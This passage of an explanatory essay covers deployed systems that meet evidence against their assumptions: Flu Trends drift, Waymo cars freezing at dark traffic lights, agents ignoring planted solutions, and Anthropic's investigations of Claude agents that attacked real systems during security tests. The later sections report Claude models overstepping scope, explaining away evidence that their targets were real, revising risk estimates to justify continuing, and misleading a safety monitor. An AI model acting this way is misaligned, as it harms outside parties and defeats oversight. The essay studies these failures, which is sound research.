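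The official figures came out about two weeks later, so each estimate could be checked against them. Suppose a tester had bet each week that the next estimate would be too high, multiplying the capital by 1.5 if it was and by 0.5 if it wasn't. Eight overestimates in a row would have raised the capital from 1 to 25.6. The test's guarantee against false alarms would not strictly hold, because flu estimates that are too high one week tend to be too high the next, even in a sound model. But this persistence was also a warning, and Lazer and colleagues pointed out that a forecast based only on the delayed official figures would have been more accurate.

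The reason the correlation broke is less clear. News about flu may have led healthy people to search for symptoms, and Google kept changing its search engine in ways that encouraged certain searches. Both would have raised the estimates, so the record of errors doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Missing answers and uncounted failures

Flu Trends was unusual in that its predictions could be checked against correct answers within two weeks. In hospitals, an expert often has to go back through records and images to find the correct answer. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) says this takes too much time and expertise to be practical, and notes that radiologists often resist requests to check a tool's results as they work. It proposes using a group of language models instead. This would take less expert time, but the language models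 are also trained, so a change in how radiologists write reports could affect them too.

A deployed prediction system can change the outcomes used to evaluate it. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the records will count the alert as false. The model can therefore appear to get worse because its alerts help prevent sepsis. To distinguish this from a real decline, a hospital would have to withhold some alerts, which is hard to justify if they help patients.

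Engineers who detect a change in their data can't reliably judge its importance from its size. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that, in a data pipeline, a fault that empties a whole group of columns might have little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating another input could do serious damage. The paper's method estimates how much performance each repair would recover, so that engineers can start with the repairs that would help most.

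Regulators have begun to address the monitoring of deployed systems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data throughout the systems' lifetime. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, including how to detect drift. Neither step specifies which monitor to use or how many false alarms are acceptable.

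The cases described here are a biased sample, because in each one someone had the data to check the system, checked it, and published the result. The Michigan hospital had researchers who could test Epic's model on tens of thousands of stays, and the official flu figures were public. A small hospital with the same model and no research staff could have had the same failure without anyone writing about it. The number of published failures therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate, and a system with no reported failures may never have been checked.

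### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, and that driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

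Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage, attributes the failure to a backlog of confirmation requests. The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

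By Waymo's account, the cars detected the unusual situation and requested help, but it came too late. Waymo doesn't specify who answers the requests, though Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, says a human does. Waymo also doesn't say how many requests there were, how many people were answering them or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't tell how badly the system was overloaded.

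A backlog of requests from cars can grow quickly. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At a normal rate of five requests a minute, nobody waits long. If an outage raises the rate to 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a request then will wait half an hour for an answer. Each stopped car may also block others and prompt new requests.

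Waymo had planned for its cars to encounter a dark traffic light, but not for thousands to go dark at once. Each car still met the lights one at a time, and no single light looked unusual. Waymo says that it set up the cars' confirmation requests during its early deployment, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. But a threshold for requesting confirmation that suits a few cars can produce more requests than people can answer when a whole fleet meets the same problem at once.

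A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes a related difficulty. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could require moving cars in a particular order. Remote assistance that treats each car as a separate case may not be able to work out that order.

Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since begun to give its cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the backlog in the next power cut, but it also means that fewer of the cars' decisions at those intersections will get a second check.

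## Language-model agents that meet evidence against their assumptions

Waymo's engineers had planned for dark traffic lights and given the cars a rule for them, but nobody can write a rule for everything a language-model agent may meet. In such an agent, a language model writes a command, a program executes it and adds the output to the model's context, and the cycle repeats. Evidence against an assumption arrives as text, and the model's written reasoning often shows how it interpreted that text.

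Suppose a user tells an agent that a customer database is a practice copy, but new orders appear in it before the agent deletes its records. The agent may fail to notice the orders and never mention them. It may explain them away, for example by concluding that the practice copy generates fake orders. Or it may recognize the problem, writing that the database is probably live, and delete the records anyway. The agent deletes the records in all three cases, so researchers need more than its actions to tell which failure occurred.

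### Solutions left where agents would find them

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in agents' working environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. On AppWorld, a set of everyday chores in simulated apps, such as sending messages, it was an extra command whose help text included the words "returns the complete solution to this task".

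The researchers counted a solution as seen if it appeared in the output of one of the agent's commands, and as used if the agent then referred to it in a command, for example to open it. They tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at its highest reasoning setting, and GLM-4.7:

| Task set and model | Runs where the agent saw the solution | Runs where it used the solution | Success on original tasks | Success with solution present |
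|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 62.0% |
| SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| SWE-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |
| AppWorld, GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 63.3% | 62.3% |

On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for the solution command in 97.54% of runs but called the command in only 0.53%. It failed 57% of the runs, so the command could often have helped. On Terminal-Bench, it left more than half of the solution files it saw unopened, although the prompt instructed agents to investigate every file they discovered before going on.

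Several changes affected how often agents used the solutions:

- **Reasoning effort.** At low, medium and high effort, gpt-oss-120b used 18%, 37% and 46% of the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench. On AppWorld the rate stayed near zero at every setting.
- **Prompts.** With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of Terminal-Bench runs. An instruction to explore first raised this to 29%, and the instruction to investigate every file raised it to 37%.
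- **Tools.** On SWE-Bench, giving gpt-oss-120b a file editor as well as the command line lowered use from 17.4% to 11.3% in one agent program and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another.
- **Narrow fine-tuning.** One version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned only on AppWorld tasks, used the solution in 3.7% of AppWorld runs. A version fine-tuned on a broader set of terminal tasks used it in 6.3%.

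Engländer and colleagues write that the settings that make agents most responsive also give the best results on the original tasks, but this is true only of the prompts, not the tools. The instruction to investigate every file made agents more responsive and raised success on the original Terminal-Bench from 40.0% to 44.5%. The editor made agents less likely to use the solution but better at the original tasks, perhaps because an agent with a good editor has less reason to look around.

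The evidence on fine-tuning is also mixed. On Terminal-Bench, the version fine-tuned on AppWorld used fewer solutions than the broader version, mainly because it saw fewer. Both used a little over 60% of the solutions they saw. On SWE-Bench, a version fine-tuned on software repairs used more solutions than the terminal version (21.5% against 14.8%). Narrow training seemed to make the model's attempts more alike. On the original AppWorld, the narrow version solved more tasks with one attempt (43.8% against 34.7%) but slightly fewer with ten (62.0% against 64.3%).

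### Overlooking a solution or declining to use it

An agent might see a solution but not use it because it suspects a trap or thinks that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues tested this on runs in which an agent saw a solution and never used it. They had GLM-4.7 read what the agent wrote in the three steps after seeing the solution. GLM-4.7 found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. Agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs, depending on the model and task set.

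Of the runs where gpt-oss-120b saw a solution and didn't use it, it never mentioned the solution in 50% of them on Terminal-Bench, 78% on AppWorld and 97% on SWE-Bench. In most of the others, it mentioned the solution and then went on to something else. In one AppWorld run, it listed "solution" among the available apps and then looked up how to use the phone app.

This is good evidence against open refusal, but a model's output doesn't always include its reasons. If its training had discouraged cheating, it might ignore a solution without comment. Two other results make that less likely. An agent that avoids anything labeled as a solution should be more likely to open a file called README.md, but gpt-oss-120b used the solution about equally often under that name (37.5%) and as solution.sh (37.1%). And when the researchers sent a message after the agent found the solution, asking whether anything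 it had observed might be relevant, use of the solution rose from 37% to 53%. The message did not give permission to use the solution, so the increase is better explained by the agent having overlooked the solution than by its having held back from using it.

When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to find the file and run it, it did so in 95% of runs, so it was able to use the solutions. But the instruction would also have removed any doubt about whether it was allowed to use them.

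Engländer and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. In the expert demonstrations that agents learn from, the output of each command fits the expert's plan, so the model learns to look for particular information and act on it, but gets no practice in responding to unexpected information. The researchers tried three kinds of fine-tuning to correct this, including one in which files disappeared and came back partway through a task, but none made agents use unexpected information more often.

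Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, emphasize that new observations change only a frozen model's context, a limit close to the one Sutton described. That limit can't explain these results by itself, because the solution was already in the context and the same frozen model used it when told to.

### Claude models told that they were offline

An agent that overlooks a solution fails its task. In a series of security tests at Anthropic, agents disregarded evidence against something they had been told, with consequences for outsiders. In each test, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organization's computers. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. In four incidents, comprising seven runs, models gained unauthorized access to real systems.

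Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the three incidents known at the time and described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were offline, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Anthropic also took some comfort from the most recent model, which stopped once it realized that its target was real.

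In September Anthropic revised this account, writing that it had relied too heavily on Claude's own statements to describe what Claude believed. After a longer investigation, it attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

Anthropic was investigating its own models and has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's assessment of a different document, based only on that document.

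### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. To test whether the model could recognize signs of the real internet, the investigators showed each output from the run to fresh instances of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had treated 1% as signs of the real internet and 72% as part of the simulation, and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

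Mythos 5 could therefore recognize the evidence. The gap somewhat overstates the bias, because the investigators asked the fresh instances a direct question and did not show them the prompt that ruled out internet access. A model with good reason to expect a simulation should interpret an ambiguous output differently from a model without that reason.

But that expectation should weaken as contrary evidence builds up. Suppose the prompt makes the odds 1,000 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each independent sign is four times as likely on the real internet. After five signs the odds are about even, and after ten they are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the real internet. If the model instead assumes a simulation that copies the internet perfectly, every sign is equally likely either way, so no sign produces a prediction error and the odds never change. Mythos 5 often reasoned this way. After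 finding many real web domains, it wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers soon after it had committed to its plan, but in only about 15% by action 250 of 1,881. The rate was near zero when it published the software, although the transcript by then contained far more evidence that the internet was real. The rate rose back to about 40% after the agent program condensed the earlier text to save space, so the answers depended heavily on what was in the context.

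### Changing the evidence

Anthropic tested whether the evidence affected Mythos 5's actions by editing the transcript and letting the model continue from there. When Anthropic strengthened the signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. It acted outside the test environment in about 45% of continuations with or without the stronger signs.

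Mythos 5's behavior did change when the investigators added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation. With that line added, it never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. This resembles the behavior of an agent that proceeds unless it is nearly certain of doing harm. Such an agent may respond to evidence in its reasoning long before the evidence affects its actions.

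Mythos 5 also lowered its estimate of the risk when asked to justify itself. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then changed the figure to between 1% and 2% when the investigators asked why it was proceeding, although it had learned nothing new about the target. In 56% of the cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm and was asked this question, it then said it was certain that the environment was simulated. In 7%, it stopped or limited its actions.

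A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope worked best when it was recent:

| Model turns since the reminder | Share of replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. All these replays start partway through a run, after the model has taken many steps toward its goal, so they show less about how it would behave if it had the same evidence from the start.

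### A model that tested its assumption

After its assigned target shut down, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 found that it could reach the internet and used about 50,000 tokens investigating whether it was in a simulation. Genuine security certificates suggested that the internet was real, but a missing public data store and some implausibly fast replies suggested that it was a copy. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet and then broke into a system unrelated to the test.

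In its reasoning, the model had counted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a fresh instance counted 66%. The model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays. When Anthropic asked whether it had treated the evidence unevenly, it always conceded at least some bias, and in 28% of answers it changed its conclusion.

Much later, the model recognized the name of a real company and stopped, the behavior that had encouraged Anthropic in July. But when the investigators replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions brought another independent 5.5% chance of backing off, half of the runs would stop within about 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, some runs might never stop.

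What the model wrote about its situation strongly affected what it did. In replays, it backed off every time the investigators started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

An easier way to quit the task would also have helped. When new instructions let the model end a broken task without penalty, it did so within four turns of losing its target in every replay. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied in less depth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work.

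### A real target that the model assumed was permitted

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was dealing with a real company's website, but took the company to be part of the exercise. The company had nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. When Anthropic questioned the model at various points in the attack, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorized to access the system 75% of the time.

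More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model was already treating it as real. The model acted against the website in 69% of unmodified replays and 67% of replays that included a record showing that the company's web domain was years old. A notice on the website prohibiting access lowered the rate to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read material and changed nothing. A note from the operator prohibiting access lowered the rate to zero.

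Opus 4.7 almost never examined its key assumption about permission. Its reasoning questioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of replays. But when the investigators asked who had granted permission, it always admitted that nobody had. It behaved much like the agents that overlooked a solution until a message prompted them to reflect.

### How far the evidence separates the three failures

Failing to notice is the easiest of the three to identify. The agent's reasoning does not mention the evidence, and a neutral question often gets the agent to respond to it. Most of the unused solutions fit this description, as does Opus 4.7's assumption about permission.

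Explaining evidence away is much harder to distinguish from noticing it and disregarding it, because a model can write the same sentence in either case. "This must be simulated" may report a biased conclusion that the model then acts on, or it may be an excuse for something the model would have done anyway. The internal research model's behavior looks more like explaining away, since changing its stated conclusion changed what it did. The case of Mythos 5 is less clear, because it explained away much of the evidence but also kept going when edits made it write that its target might be real.

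A separate incident supports the view that Mythos 5 sometimes noticed evidence against its assumptions but carried on anyway. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the model's security skills with internet access deliberately turned on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that these actions did no real-world harm.

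*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. A direct question may draw the model's attention to the harm, so its answer doesn't prove that it had considered the harm before it attacked.

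Investigators can also look for beliefs that a model doesn't state. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation, the translation suggested that something was real. The translations can include invented content, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that the operators would not read its answers (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). It may therefore have fitted some of its denials to the reader, but most of its answers were denials even in private.

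Explaining away can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its Claude-based monitors on the transcripts, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning is not a general solution, however. In the internal research model's run, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm.

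### Later models and training by reward

Anthropic then gave several models a simulated version of the test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, an unusually high rate. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. But the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had rates of only 21% and 22%, so the results don't show steady improvement over time.

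The newer models did serious harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behavior. The rates therefore don't measure how often these models would harm a real system that they had mistaken for a simulation.

The results also can't be attributed to associative learning alone. Developers first train these models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward them for completing tasks. That reward could make a model persist regardless of what it predicts, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the wall after the coin had moved.

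A learned association may still explain part of the behavior. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean toward concluding that it is in a simulation. That conclusion was right in training but wrong in the incidents, just as the rule that sand means camel fails on the desert farm. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. This became rarer as training went on, so reward does not seem to have strengthened it.

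Reward can also reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic continued training from a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. To separate the effects of prediction and reward, researchers would want to run the same tests on a model trained only to predict text. But Engländer and colleagues note that such models can't operate as agents, so nobody can yet measure how they respond to evidence they find.
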